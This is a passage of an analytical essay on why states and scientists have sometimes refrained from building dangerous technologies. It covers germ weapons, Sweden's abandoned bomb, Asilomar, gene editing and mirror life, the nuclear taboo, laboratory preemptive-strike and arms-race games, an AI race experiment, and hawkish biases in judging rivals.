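The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. Defectors exposed Soviet violations around 1990. By then the United States had refrained from making germ weapons through four changes of president, and it continued to do so after the violations were proven.

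### Sweden's bomb

Sweden had no nuclear weapons and no formal allies, and the Soviet Union was just across the Baltic. Swedish defence scientists began studying atomic weapons in 1945, and in 1954 the supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly argued that Sweden needed them. Sweden had its own uranium and was planning reactors that could have supplied plutonium. In a 1957 poll, about 40 per cent of Swedes favoured a Swedish bomb, slightly more than opposed it.

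The governing Social Democrats were divided, and the party's women's federation campaigned against the bomb. Prime Minister Tage Erlander put off the decision. Officially, scientists could study only how to protect Sweden from a nuclear attack, but the government defined this loosely enough that they could keep learning about bomb design. Public support fell, and by the second half of the 1960s fewer than one Swede in five wanted the bomb. Many officers had also lost interest because the bomb would have taken money from aircraft and other conventional forces. Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and accepted international inspection.

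The Soviet Union already had the bomb, so Sweden's choice did not depend on trusting the Soviets not to build one. Swedes had to decide whether a small arsenal would deter an attack or attract one. They could also expect some American help. In 1994 a government commission described how Sweden, though officially neutral, had secretly prepared to receive Western military assistance.

Of the three governments' decisions, Sweden's is the best evidence that values changed, because public opinion reversed in about a decade while the Soviet threat remained. The change was far too quick to be inherited. But Swedes were also changing their minds about whether the bomb would be useful, and it is hard to separate that from a change in values using polls. Sweden still has no nuclear weapons, but in 2024, after Russia's full invasion of Ukraine, it joined NATO and came under its allies' nuclear protection.

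### Scientists who paused their own work

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Other biologists warned him that the bacteria might spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of work with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. One kind would have given bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other DNA from animal viruses.

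About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most experiments under precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. They also agreed to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments. The American government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

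As far as anyone knows, scientists everywhere observed the pause. This took some self-control, because biologists compete hard to be first. But they compete by publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have exposed whoever did it. People making weapons in secret don't need to publish, and Soviet military scientists took up genetic engineering in the same decade. The pause was also short, and the scientists hoped to avoid stricter laws by regulating themselves.

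The taboo on editing genes that children inherit has had to last longer. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, and that none expressly permitted them. Grace finds it notable that countries barely pursue the technology, even though it could make them more competitive and they have not explicitly coordinated to avoid it.

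The temptation to edit embryos has been modest so far, because parents can usually avoid a serious inherited disease by screening embryos, and any national advantage would take decades to appear. In 2025 three scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium, while American start-ups raised money to research embryo editing. At the start of 2026 the prohibitions still held in most countries, and nobody had publicly confirmed the birth of any gene-edited children beyond the three from He Jiankui's experiment. But he had worked largely in secret, so other attempts might be hard to detect.

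Biologists have objected to "mirror life" much earlier in its development. Proteins and DNA can each take two mirror-image forms, and all known organisms use the same one of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, so immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and argued that nobody should build one without compelling evidence of safety. Some of these scientists had been working towards mirror cells themselves. In 2025 a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a moratorium.

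At the start of 2026, there was no binding international ban on mirror bacteria, and nobody had come close to building one. Researchers disagreed mainly about how much of the preliminary work to stop, since mirror molecules might make useful drugs. Many of these molecules can be made without a living mirror cell, so most researchers lose little by not trying to create one. A mirror plague would also threaten whoever released it, so even a distrustful government has little reason to race.

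| Case | Was there a feared rival? | What did restraint cost? | Could others check? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Yes | Substantial military strength, but it saved money | Mostly | Almost 15 years |
| American germ weapons | Yes | Little, given nuclear weapons | No | Since 1969 |
| Swedish bomb | Yes | Possibly a deterrent | After 1968 | Since the 1960s |
| Recombinant DNA | Only competing scientists | Months of delay | Through publication | Until the planned meeting |
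| Heritable editing | Not much | Little so far | With difficulty | He broke it in 2018 |
| Mirror life | Not yet | Little so far | Partly | Too early to tell |

Nixon's restraint was the hardest to check, but it required little sacrifice. Japan gave up a lot, but other countries could check its restraint by looking at its shipyards. Sweden's restraint comes closest to being both a large sacrifice and independent of a rival's promises, though many Swedish officers had decided that the bomb was a poor use of money.

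### Why nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945

Nine countries have about 12,000 nuclear warheads between them, and none has used one in war since Nagasaki. Countries can refrain from using a weapon and still race to build more. But if moral feeling explains this restraint, it has influenced leaders in some very dangerous situations.

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a taboo helps explain why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945. She defines the taboo as a widely shared belief that using them first would be wrong. She compares American decisions in 1945, when this belief barely existed, with those in Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to treat nuclear weapons much like any others. Dulles complained that moral feeling stood in the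 way and looked for ways to dispel it. By 1991, she argues, senior officials hardly considered using nuclear weapons against Iraq a serious option.

Deterrence is the obvious alternative explanation. Each superpower could expect retaliation from the other, so neither needed moral reasons to hold back. This explains restraint in direct confrontations between them well, but it explains restraint in wars against countries without nuclear weapons less well. In the Gulf War, Iraq had neither a nuclear weapon nor a patron willing to use one for it. Defenders of deterrence can reply that North Korea and North Vietnam did have powerful patrons, and that American leaders worried about what those patrons might do.

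Nuclear weapons may also have been poorly suited to these wars. In the 1960s scientists advising the Pentagon concluded that small nuclear weapons would achieve little against scattered troops in Vietnam, and that American bases would be very vulnerable if the enemy obtained some too. Colin Powell, America's top general during the Gulf War, had his staff study a nuclear attack on an Iraqi armoured division. It would have needed a considerable number of weapons, and he wrote that the results unnerved him.

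T. V. Paul offers a more modest version of Tannenwald's view in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009). He thinks leaders worry about their country's reputation and about setting a precedent others might follow. They can worry about these things without finding nuclear use unthinkable.

Separating these explanations calls for a case where a nuclear strike would have been very useful and entirely safe for the attacker, but few cases come close. When only America had nuclear weapons, in the late 1940s, it had few of them and no major war to fight. The explanations also support each other, because armies that expect never to get permission to use a weapon put more effort into alternatives, which makes the weapon less useful.

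Dulles's case is the most revealing because he saw the taboo as an obstacle and didn't share it. A norm can restrain a leader who rejects it if voters and allies hold it. The public has learned to accept the norm, while such a leader faces it as an outside constraint. Non-use is therefore better evidence about Eisenhower's voters and allies than about Eisenhower. Survey experiments have since raised doubts about how firmly ordinary citizens hold the norm.

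### Whether restraint has become part of what people want

Rival states agreed to limit their weapons long before anyone could have claimed that human nature had changed. In 1817 Britain and the United States, which had recently been at war, agreed to keep all but a few small warships off the Great Lakes. Argentina and Chile agreed to limit their navies in 1902. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study attributes both agreements, and those of the 1920s, partly to worries about cost.

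The same person can also race and then stop. In 1909 Arthur Balfour, the leader of the British opposition, attacked the government for ordering too few dreadnoughts. In 1922 he signed the Washington Naval Treaty for Britain. He was 73 and had lived through the First World War, which may well have changed him. But Britain's main naval rival had also changed, from Germany to a friendly United States that could outspend it, and this would have been reason enough to sign.

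A better argument for change is that norms accumulate. The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described in 1998 how this can happen. Campaigners persuade a few governments to adopt a norm, others copy them to look respectable, and eventually people take the norm for granted. Someone brought up with a norm against germ warfare finds the idea repellent without having to weigh its advantages. If that has happened widely, human nature has changed in the broad sense that includes learned dispositions, even though nothing inherited has changed.

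There is some evidence for this. In the 1960s the American government openly ran a germ weapons programme, whereas today no government admits to wanting one. Governments that cheat have to hide the work, which makes it slower and harder. But leaders who merely feared punishment would also hide it, and the Soviet programme grew very large despite having to be hidden.

Norms can also disappear quickly. The United States entered the First World War largely because German submarines were sinking merchant ships without warning, and afterwards many Americans expected governments to outlaw the practice. In 1936 the naval powers agreed that submarines must not sink merchant ships without first getting the passengers and crew to safety. The United States abandoned that rule on the first day of its war with Japan.

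A more recent test is the 1997 treaty banning mines designed to kill or injure people. More than 160 countries joined it, and the campaign behind it became a standard example of how to establish a norm. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave, citing the threat from Russia. People had not had generations to forget the case against mines. The five countries border Russia or its ally Belarus, and the danger to them had grown, while most other members faced no such danger and stayed.

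The United States was slow to rearm in the 1930s, which fits the prediction that learned values outlast the conditions that favoured them, but the delay lasted only years. The American norm against germ weapons has survived far longer, though no president since Nixon has faced a threat that germ weapons would counter better than the weapons he already had.

The lists of abandoned technologies also cannot show that restraint is becoming more common. Maas's 160 candidates are not a representative sample, and scientists can now build a far larger number of dangerous technologies than they could in 1817. Even if the number of refusals has risen, the share of dangerous technologies that people refuse to build could have stayed the same or fallen.

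## Laboratory games about striking and arming first

A government may hold back out of prudence, thrift or conscience, and the historical record seldom shows which. Experimenters can simplify the choice by putting two strangers in a situation where attacking earns nothing, so that greed cannot explain an attack. They can then see how many people attack anyway because they fear the other person will.

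### The preemptive strike game

*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) describes a game in which two players each received 1,500 yen and had a button on a computer screen. The players knew nothing about each other and had 60 seconds to decide whether to press. If neither did, both kept all their money. The first to press paid 100 yen, while the other player lost 1,000 yen and could no longer press.

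A greedy player has no reason to press, because nobody can end up with more than the 1,500 yen that each player gets if neither presses. A spiteful player does have a reason, since pressing first leaves them 900 yen ahead of the other player rather than even. So does a frightened player, because being struck is much worse than striking.

To separate spite from fear, the researchers ran another version in which only one player could press. That player could still pay 100 yen to ruin the other but had no attack to fear. Only 1 of 26 pressed, compared with 16 of 32 when both players could press.

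If both players press, each has a roughly even chance of being faster, so pressing is worth 950 yen on average. A player therefore gains 450 yen by pressing if the stranger also presses, but loses 100 yen by pressing if the stranger does not. The trust threshold is 450/(450 + 100), or about 82 per cent, which is how sure a player must be that the stranger will not press before holding back becomes the better choice.

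The players' fear was justified, because half of them did press. At that rate, pressing earned about 1,175 yen on average and waiting earned 1,000. Yet hardly any of the players would have attacked someone harmless.

### Whether the strikers were afraid

*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017) reports a later experiment with a less dangerous version of the game. Each of 176 students at Hokkaido University received 1,000 yen, and a victim lost only 500. This time 34 students, or 19 per cent, pressed. Because so few did, students who pressed out of fear earned less on average than those who waited, about 861 yen compared with 904.

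The researchers also asked the students how satisfied they would be with each outcome. Of the 176 students, 157 preferred mutual restraint to a successful strike, and only five preferred the strike. Among the 34 who had pressed the button, 17 preferred mutual restraint and 12 liked the two outcomes equally. Those who pressed it also said they had worried more beforehand that the other player would be faster, rating their concern at 5.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.7 for the rest. But they answered after the game, so some may have been making excuses for their choice.

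An experiment in China makes fear and spite look harder to separate. Liu, Song and Li (2022), in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, tested 140 students with stakes in the same proportions as in the 2013 experiment. Under threat, 57 per cent pressed the button. But 32 per cent pressed even when the other player had no button, compared with 1 in 26 in the original. The threat raised the strike rate by 24 percentage points, compared with 46 in the original.

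Some of those students may have pressed out of spite. The instructions may also have confused them, because they asked players to protect their capital and described pressing as a way to stop the other player from causing a loss, even though the other player in the safe version could do nothing. Students in that version still rated their fear at 1.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.9 for those under threat.

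Liu and colleagues then added a blue button. Like the red one, it disarmed the other player, but it cost both players the same small amount. Among students under threat, 46 per cent pressed blue, 13 per cent pressed red and 41 per cent pressed neither. So most of those who acted wanted protection and chose the less harmful way to get it. Among students who faced no threat, 17 per cent still pressed red. The threat made so little difference to how many pressed red that perhaps one student in seven had some reason other than fear. In Baliga and Sjöström's model of arms races, a far smaller hostile minority can frighten everyone else.

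The next table compares the one-on-one experiments. In one of them, from *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016), players had five minutes to think before the game began. The thresholds assume that both players are equally fast.

| Experiment | Share of money a victim lost | Trust threshold | Players who struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues, 2013 | 67% | 82% | 50%, then 30% in a second study |
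| Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016 | 80% | 60% | 42% |
| Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017 | 50% | 67% | 19% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2022 | 67% | 82% | 57% |

People struck least when a strike did the least damage, as one would expect if they were afraid. But the strike rates do not follow the threshold closely. The 2016 game required the least trust, yet more than twice as many people struck in it as in the 2017 game. Players may have thought mainly about how much they could lose, and small samples and different instructions probably explain some of the variation. Finding out would require an experiment that changed only the damage.

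### Strangers, foreigners and groups

One evolutionary theory holds that the human tendencies to help one's own group and to attack outsiders evolved together. If so, even a trivial division into groups might provoke attacks. The 2017 experiment tested this by asking students whether they preferred Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky and grouping them by their answers. The students felt slightly closer to their own group. But 17 of the 88 who faced a fellow member struck, as did 17 of the 88 who faced an outsider. In the second study of 2013, the rates were 29 and 32 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

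The 2017 sample was only large enough to reliably detect a gap of about 20 points, so a smaller bias could have gone unnoticed. Still, Machery gave bias against outsiders as an example of a trait that might belong to human nature, and a group label alone did not produce a detectable bias here.

National flags did have an effect. Jing, Gries and colleagues (2017), in *War or Peace?*, had 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students play against someone from each of the three countries. They knew only the other player's nationality, and the victim of a strike lost everything. Chinese students struck Japanese players 20 percentage points more often than they struck other Chinese players, and Americans 12 points more often. Japanese students struck Chinese players 25 points more often than other Japanese players, and Americans 11 points more often. American students treated all three nationalities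 alike. (Striking was relatively more expensive in the American version, so the comparisons within each country are safer than those between countries.)

Expectations differed in much the same way. Chinese students expected strikes from 34 per cent of their compatriots, 45 per cent of Japanese players and 46 per cent of Americans. American students expected strikes from about half the players of every nationality. In all three countries, students who expected more strikes from foreigners were more likely to strike foreigners themselves.

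When Jing and colleagues offered the strikers a blue button, most switched to it. But 24 per cent of all the Japanese students still chose the red button against Chinese players, and 15 per cent of all the Chinese students did so against Japanese players. Fear cannot easily explain those choices, because the blue button offered the same protection. The painters' names had made no difference, so the hostility probably came from what students had learned about particular countries.

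In a second experiment, 127 American adults watched a short CNN interview about economic relations with China before playing. After a gloomy interview, they struck Chinese players 13 percentage points more often than Japanese players. After a more hopeful one, the gap was 3 points, which could be chance. The difference between the two interviews' effects on strikes fell just short of statistical significance. The gloomy interview made people angrier about China's rise but did not measurably reduce their trust in Chinese people or their government. If the effect on strikes holds up, a few minutes of television can change how people treat a rival without changing their lasting dispositions.

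Governments usually make such decisions in groups, and people tend to think groups are more aggressive than individuals. The 2016 experiment therefore compared individuals with teams of three, using 399 students. Teams struck lone individuals 72 per cent of the time and other teams 44 per cent of the time. Individuals struck teams 34 per cent of the time, a little less than they struck other individuals. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues had expected both individuals and teams to strike more often against teams.

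The researchers offered two explanations afterwards. A team had more to lose in total, since a strike cost each of its three members 400 yen. Or the team may have attacked because it expected a lone opponent to be terrified of it and strike first. The experiment doesn't directly support either explanation, but the result is a reason to doubt that superior strength makes people feel secure enough to wait.

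### Arming as well as striking

Players in a game with a single decision have no time to build trust or stockpile weapons. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) instead had pairs accumulate earnings over many rounds. In any round, a player could "deactivate" the other, who then lost everything earned so far and most of what was still to come, and could not strike back. They found no pure nastiness, but players strongly feared it in each other, and up to 80 per cent struck. Hostility was much lower where players came to trust each other.

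Abbink and colleagues then added weapons in an experiment with 228 students at Monash University in Australia, the first of two studies that the University of Nottingham published as discussion papers. In each round, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery, could buy one rocket for AU$1, and could strike for AU$1.50. A strike destroyed only the opponent if the attacker had more rockets, both players if they had the same number, and only the attacker if he had fewer. A destroyed player lost all past lottery winnings and 90 per cent of future ones. The instructions called the rockets "tokens".

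Players who cared only about money, and were certain that the other player did too, would never buy a rocket or strike. Most of the real players bought rockets, and many struck. The researchers ran four versions of the game.

| Version | Pairs that stayed peaceful | Average spent on rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Players see each other's rockets | 16 of 29 (55%) | $7.22 |
| Players cannot see each other's rockets | 26 of 29 (90%) | $7.60 |
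| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 9 of 30 (30%) | $2.43 |
| Half-rocket lead, plus trade | 19 of 26 (73%) | $3.27 |

In the first version, peace was usually expensive, because in 12 of the 16 peaceful pairs the players stayed level by both buying a rocket every round. In the other 17 of the 29 pairs, one player got ahead at some point, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike. Nine of the strikes came as soon as the attacker gained a lead.

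When one player started half a rocket ahead, a balance was impossible, and 70 per cent of pairs ended in a strike. Nine leaders struck in the first round. A large lead was safer than a small one. In seven of the nine peaceful pairs, one player was at least a rocket and a half ahead. Players could buy at most one rocket a round, so that leader could wait to see what the other did. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, a close rival is also more dangerous than a distant one.

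Hiding the rockets almost eliminated strikes, because an attacker could not tell whether a strike would backfire. But players still spent about as much on weapons as before, and this arms race is the part of the game most like a race for technology. Of those who bought rockets in the first two versions, 82 per cent later said they had bought them as insurance against a strike, and fewer than 5 per cent said they had wanted to strike.

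Trade made peace more likely but did not equalise the players' rockets. In this version, players bargained over $7 each round. If they agreed how to divide it, they received their shares instead of their lottery winnings. They nearly always split it evenly, which gave each player more than any lottery prize. Striking ended the trade, so an attacker gave up those future gains as well as the $1.50. In four of these pairs, neither player ever bought a rocket.

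This game separates fear from self-interest less well than the simple button does. A player who expects ten more rounds of buying rockets can spend less by paying $1.50 to end the competition now, so some players may have struck early to save money rather than out of fear.

### Attacking a rival before it grows stronger

A country that leads in some technology may fear what its rival will demand after catching up, even if it doesn't expect an attack. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) studied this case with a game in which only the declining player could start a war, so that player had no attack to fear. Students in Nanjing played 20 rounds as either a rising or a declining power. Each round had two stages, with 10 tokens to divide in each. The rising player proposed a division, and the declining player could accept it or fight for all 20 tokens.

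Fighting cost each side 5 tokens. The declining player had an 80 per cent chance of winning a war in the first stage but only 30 per cent in the second. An immediate war was worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player could hand over at most 10 in the first stage. It could promise to hand over more later, but once it was stronger it had no reason to keep that promise. In theory, the declining player should therefore always attack at once.

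Declining players in fact attacked at once in 57 per cent of rounds. When the researchers lowered the declining player's early chance of winning to 70 per cent, an immediate war was worth only 9 tokens and theory predicted unbroken peace, yet declining players still attacked in 41 per cent of rounds. Real players responded to the incentives, but much less sharply than the theory says. (These figures count rounds, and every student played 20, so they are not comparable with the share of peaceful pairs in the rocket game.)

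With the original odds restored, binding promises reduced early wars to 44 per cent. The promises might have prevented more wars, but in about two fifths of cases the rising player still offered less than the declining player could expect from a war. Two minutes of free conversation before each round reduced early wars to 29 per cent, even though nothing the players said was binding. Keeping the same partner for all 20 rounds reduced them to 37 per cent.

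The cost of war also mattered. Early wars broke out in 72 per cent of rounds when fighting cost each side 1 token and in 27 per cent when it cost 9. In the costly version, the figure was 8 per cent when the rising player offered all 10 tokens in the first stage. The students who played the costly version were no gentler than the others, so most of the difference must come from the situation.

### A race with a safety choice

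Few experiments have put people in a race to develop a technology and let them choose how safely to do it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played such a race in pairs. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. The safe choice moved a player forward one step. The unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied the race. For a player who was always unsafe, that chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after the fifth had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

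The researchers found no difference in how careful people were when the maximum risk was 90 per cent and when it was 60, although they had predicted more care at the higher risk. Many people chose unsafe development even at 90 per cent. A general liking for risk did not predict people's choices either, though the researchers had expected people who liked taking risks to play less safely.

Neither prediction held, but Fernández Domingos and Han then found other patterns, which need a fresh test. The clearest was that players copied their rivals. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were nearly twice as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. Players who began with unsafe development also tended to continue with it.

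The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safely, being a step further ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant in an analysis that left out first-round choices. Among players who had just been unsafe themselves, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to be unsafe again.

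Unsafe choices in this experiment endangered only the player who made them. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, a careless winner could bring disaster on everyone. People might be more or less careful with other people's safety than with their own money, and we cannot tell which from this experiment.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a simulation in which more profitable strategies spread through a population, and it reproduced the broad pattern of their results. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) presents a mathematical model of firms competing to build AI with general abilities. In the model, firms in a large enough market race even though they should expect success to leave them worse off. The simulation and the model help explain why careful people might take risks, but nobody's behaviour was observed in either, so they aren't evidence of what people are like.

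### What a repeat in later decades would add

Some people in these games attack out of fear alone, but many do not. How encouraging this is depends on how many people must hold back to keep the peace. If half the players strike, two randomly chosen players will both hold back only a quarter of the time. Even at the 19 per cent rate from 2017, about a third of pairs would include at least one striker.

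The stakes were usually the price of a meal, and most of the players were students. A minister deciding on a weapon has advisers, voters and perhaps months to think. Jing and colleagues expect the same psychology to affect leaders because they grew up in the same societies, which is reasonable but untested in their experiments. The simple button also leaves out the prestige, careers and scientific curiosity that kept weapons programmes going after the original fear faded, so real rivals may race more than these players did. But they can also talk, trade and inspect each other's work, and players who could talk or trade were more peaceful.

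None of these experiments can show whether people have changed. The preemptive strike game dates from 2013, and nobody knows how students in 1950 would have played it. Strike rates rose and fell between 2013 and 2022, but the payoffs, instructions and countries also changed, so the figures do not form a trend.

A repeat in the 2040s could measure change over a generation if researchers kept the original wording, the same stakes relative to students' incomes, and the version with only one button. Without the one-button version, they could mistake a decline in spite for a decline in fear. The 50 per cent strike rate of 2013 came from only 32 people, so the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from a third to two thirds. Researchers would need nearly 400 players in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 50 to 40 per cent.

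Researchers would have to repeat the experiment in several countries and in more than one year, since a quarrel in the news might temporarily change the results. The kind of person who goes to university may also change in thirty years, so a sample of the general public would be better, though researchers would still need new students to compare with the original ones.

The most useful addition would be to ask players, before they decide, how likely they think the other player is to strike. Researchers could then tell whether people had become more willing to wait at the same perceived risk or only expected fewer strikes.

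## How citizens and leaders judge threats from rivals

Unlike players in a laboratory game, who know exactly what they can win or lose, a leader facing a real rival has to guess how strong it is, what it wants and how bad it would be to fall behind. In *Hawkish Biases*, Kahneman and Renshon (2009) argue that people's guesses about such things tend to go wrong in the same direction. They imagine a leader with two advisers, a hawk who distrusts the rival and a dove who wants to conciliate it. Common errors of judgement, they say, will make the hawk sound more convincing than he deserves to. They expect leaders to follow hawks more often than an unbiased observer would, though they don't claim that hawks are always wrong.

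### Errors that favour the hawk

The first error is overconfidence. In one survey, 94 per cent of university professors thought they taught better than the average at their institution. New small-business owners typically put their chance of success at 80 per cent or more, but about a third of such businesses succeed. If two governments each think they have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war or a race, at least one is wrong, and neither sees much reason to settle.

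People also misread motives. In a classic experiment, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers really thought. They mostly assumed that the writers believed what they had written, even when they knew that someone else had chosen the position. Psychologists call this the fundamental attribution error, which means explaining what others do by their character and overlooking the pressures on them. When people we distrust behave well, we do the opposite and credit their circumstances. A hawk who reasons this way will treat a rival's missile building as proof of hostility and assume that it scraps missiles only when forced to, so nothing the rival does will change the hawk's mind.

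The same distrust affects negotiations. Israeli Jews thought less of a real Israeli peace plan when they believed that Palestinians had proposed it. Even a fair offer from a trusted source can look bad, because people usually feel a loss more than an equal gain. Students who had just received a coffee mug wanted $7.12 to sell it, while others valued the same mug at $3.50. By the same logic, a government that agrees to cut its arsenal by a tenth will feel that loss more than the gain from its rival's matching cut.

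People will also gamble to avoid a loss. Most would rather take a 90 per cent chance of losing $1,000 than lose $900 for certain, although the average loss is the same. Kahneman and Renshon think this helps explain why leaders who are losing a war keep fighting.

Their subtlest example concerns the Sinai, which Israel captured from Egypt in 1967 and later agreed to return. Israeli hawks correctly pointed out that the territory would be very valuable in another war, but their argument left out how returning it would affect the chance of war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Israel faced a 30 per cent chance of war if it kept the Sinai and would lose one such war in five. Its risk of defeat would then be 6 per cent. If returning the Sinai cut the chance of war to 10 per cent, the risk would fall to 4 per cent, even if Israel then lost two wars in five. The argument "If war comes, we'll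 want this weapon" also leaves out the chance of war, which building the weapon may raise or lower.

Much of this evidence has nothing to do with foreign policy.

| Tendency | Evidence from ordinary life | Evidence from conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Professors, drivers, business founders | A wargame played for money |
| Misreading motives | The Castro essays | Interviews with activists in five Middle Eastern countries |
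| Discounting a rival's offers | Little cited | Tests of Israeli and Palestinian peace plans |
| Disliking concessions | Coffee mugs | Mainly an argument by analogy |
| Gambling to avoid a loss | Choices about money and lawsuits | Mainly an argument by analogy |
| Ignoring whether war will come | Two-stage bets | The debate over the Sinai |

In the wargame, players who attacked without provocation had been especially overconfident beforehand, though the effect was statistically significant only among men. The peace-plan tests are the most direct evidence, because the participants were judging a real conflict they cared about. The Sinai example is only an illustration, because Israeli hawks may have thought another war was likely whatever Israel did.

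### Errors that favour caution

Some of these biases, however, should make leaders more careful. Most people refuse a bet with an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200. A government that is content with things as they are faces a similar bet when it considers starting a war, so a dislike of losses should hold it back. Most people would also rather have $850 for certain than a 90 per cent chance of $1,000. They gamble mainly when every option looks like a loss.

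Whether this bias favors hawkish policies therefore depends on whether leaders think they have gained or lost. In 1949 American officials had just lost their monopoly on the atomic bomb, which may have made an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb more attractive. Soviet officials, who had just acquired the atomic bomb, would have been equally unwilling to give it up. Kahneman and Renshon suggest that people get used to gains faster than to losses, so both sides can feel that they are defending what is theirs.

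Optimism can also favour either hawks or doves. Kahneman and Renshon accept that leaders may be too hopeful about peace talks, and they wish that more politicians in the 1930s had blamed Hitler's conduct on his character. They noticed by chance that biases favoured hawks while drawing up a list that other researchers might have drawn up differently, and they say they have found no deep reason for the pattern.

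The political scientist Joshua Kertzer has since worked on several more direct tests. With Brian Rathbun and Caleb Pomeroy, he argues that people favour retaliation and standing firm when they judge quickly, but lean towards diplomacy when they think carefully. Their evidence includes an experiment that put people under time pressure and an analysis of Cold War texts by American foreign policy officials. They think the quick response evolved because it once helped people deter attackers. The results fit that explanation, but they would also fit a learned habit of hitting back.

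Some of the other biases vary between cultures. Kahneman and Renshon cite a study in which Japanese participants showed much less unrealistic optimism than Canadians. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe 2026), a US Army War College monograph, reviews evidence that East Asians consider a wider range of reasons for other people's behaviour than Americans do. If so, the attribution error may depend a good deal on upbringing.

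### Seeing the dispute from the other side

The natural remedy for leaders misreading a rival's motives is to have them look at the dispute from the rival's point of view. Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested this in parallel survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics, using data from 2016. Respondents considered military disputes in the South China Sea and Hawaii. Some had to think about how the other side saw the situation before saying what they wanted their own government to do.

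American and Chinese respondents both thought their own side was acting defensively and the other side offensively, which is the misperception behind the security dilemma. This misperception was stronger in China. According to Abbe, taking the other side's perspective made Americans more willing to reciprocate de-escalation, but it made Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate because they saw a conciliatory step as a sign of weakness. The effects apparently differed because people started with different beliefs about the rival. The Chinese public was more suspicious despite evidence that East Asians are less prone to the attribution error, so what people had learned about a particular rival seems to have mattered more than their general style of thinking.

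Trying to think like a rival could backfire. Someone who thinks the rival is a bully will imagine a bully's plans. In a computer game that Kahneman and Renshon describe, players who spent several minutes imagining the other players' motives and strategies became more suspicious of them and more confident that they were right.

Imagining another person's fears is also hard. *Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells, 2024) reports a survey experiment with 839 Americans. Half rated the ways climate change or illegal immigration threatened them, and the other half tried to guess the answers of people who were worried about the issue. Only the guessers who also thought the issue was dangerous did better than chance. Like the other guessers, a government that considers its own weapons harmless has to understand a fear it doesn't share.

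Some contrary evidence comes from *Patriotism or Pressure?*, a 2025 preprint that reanalyses survey data from China and the United States. It reports that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation overall, while nationalism consistently increased it. Abbe also describes a simulated arms race among Canadians in which pairs did better and were more peaceful when both partners were good at taking the other's perspective, but were less peaceful when they felt more sympathy for each other.

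Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tested other remedies on the two publics in early 2020 and mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about trade between the countries, nuclear weapons, the difference between offensive and defensive arms, or how each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these prompts clearly made people feel less threatened. But reading about trade is a much weaker experience than trading, which made pairs more peaceful in the rocket game.

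Opinions of a rival can also change quickly outside experiments. Abbe reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of China rose from 14 per cent in 2023 to 27 per cent in 2026. Americans' lasting dispositions can hardly have changed in three years, so a poll about a rival mostly measures the current state of the relationship.

### Hiroshima and a hypothetical war with Iran

Pollsters have asked about the same event, the bombing of Hiroshima, for eighty years. Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025) gathers the main results.

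| Year | Approved of the bombings or thought them justified | How pollsters asked |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 85% | In person |
| 1990 | 53% | By telephone |
| 1991–2005 | 53–59% | By telephone |
| 2015 | 56% | By telephone |
| 2025 | 35% | Mostly online, with "not sure" as an option |

*How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, published by War on the Rocks, cites a November 1945 poll in which 53.5 per cent of Americans supported dropping both atomic bombs on Japan, and another 22.7 per cent wished the United States had quickly dropped many more. It is hard to imagine so many people wishing for more bombs now.

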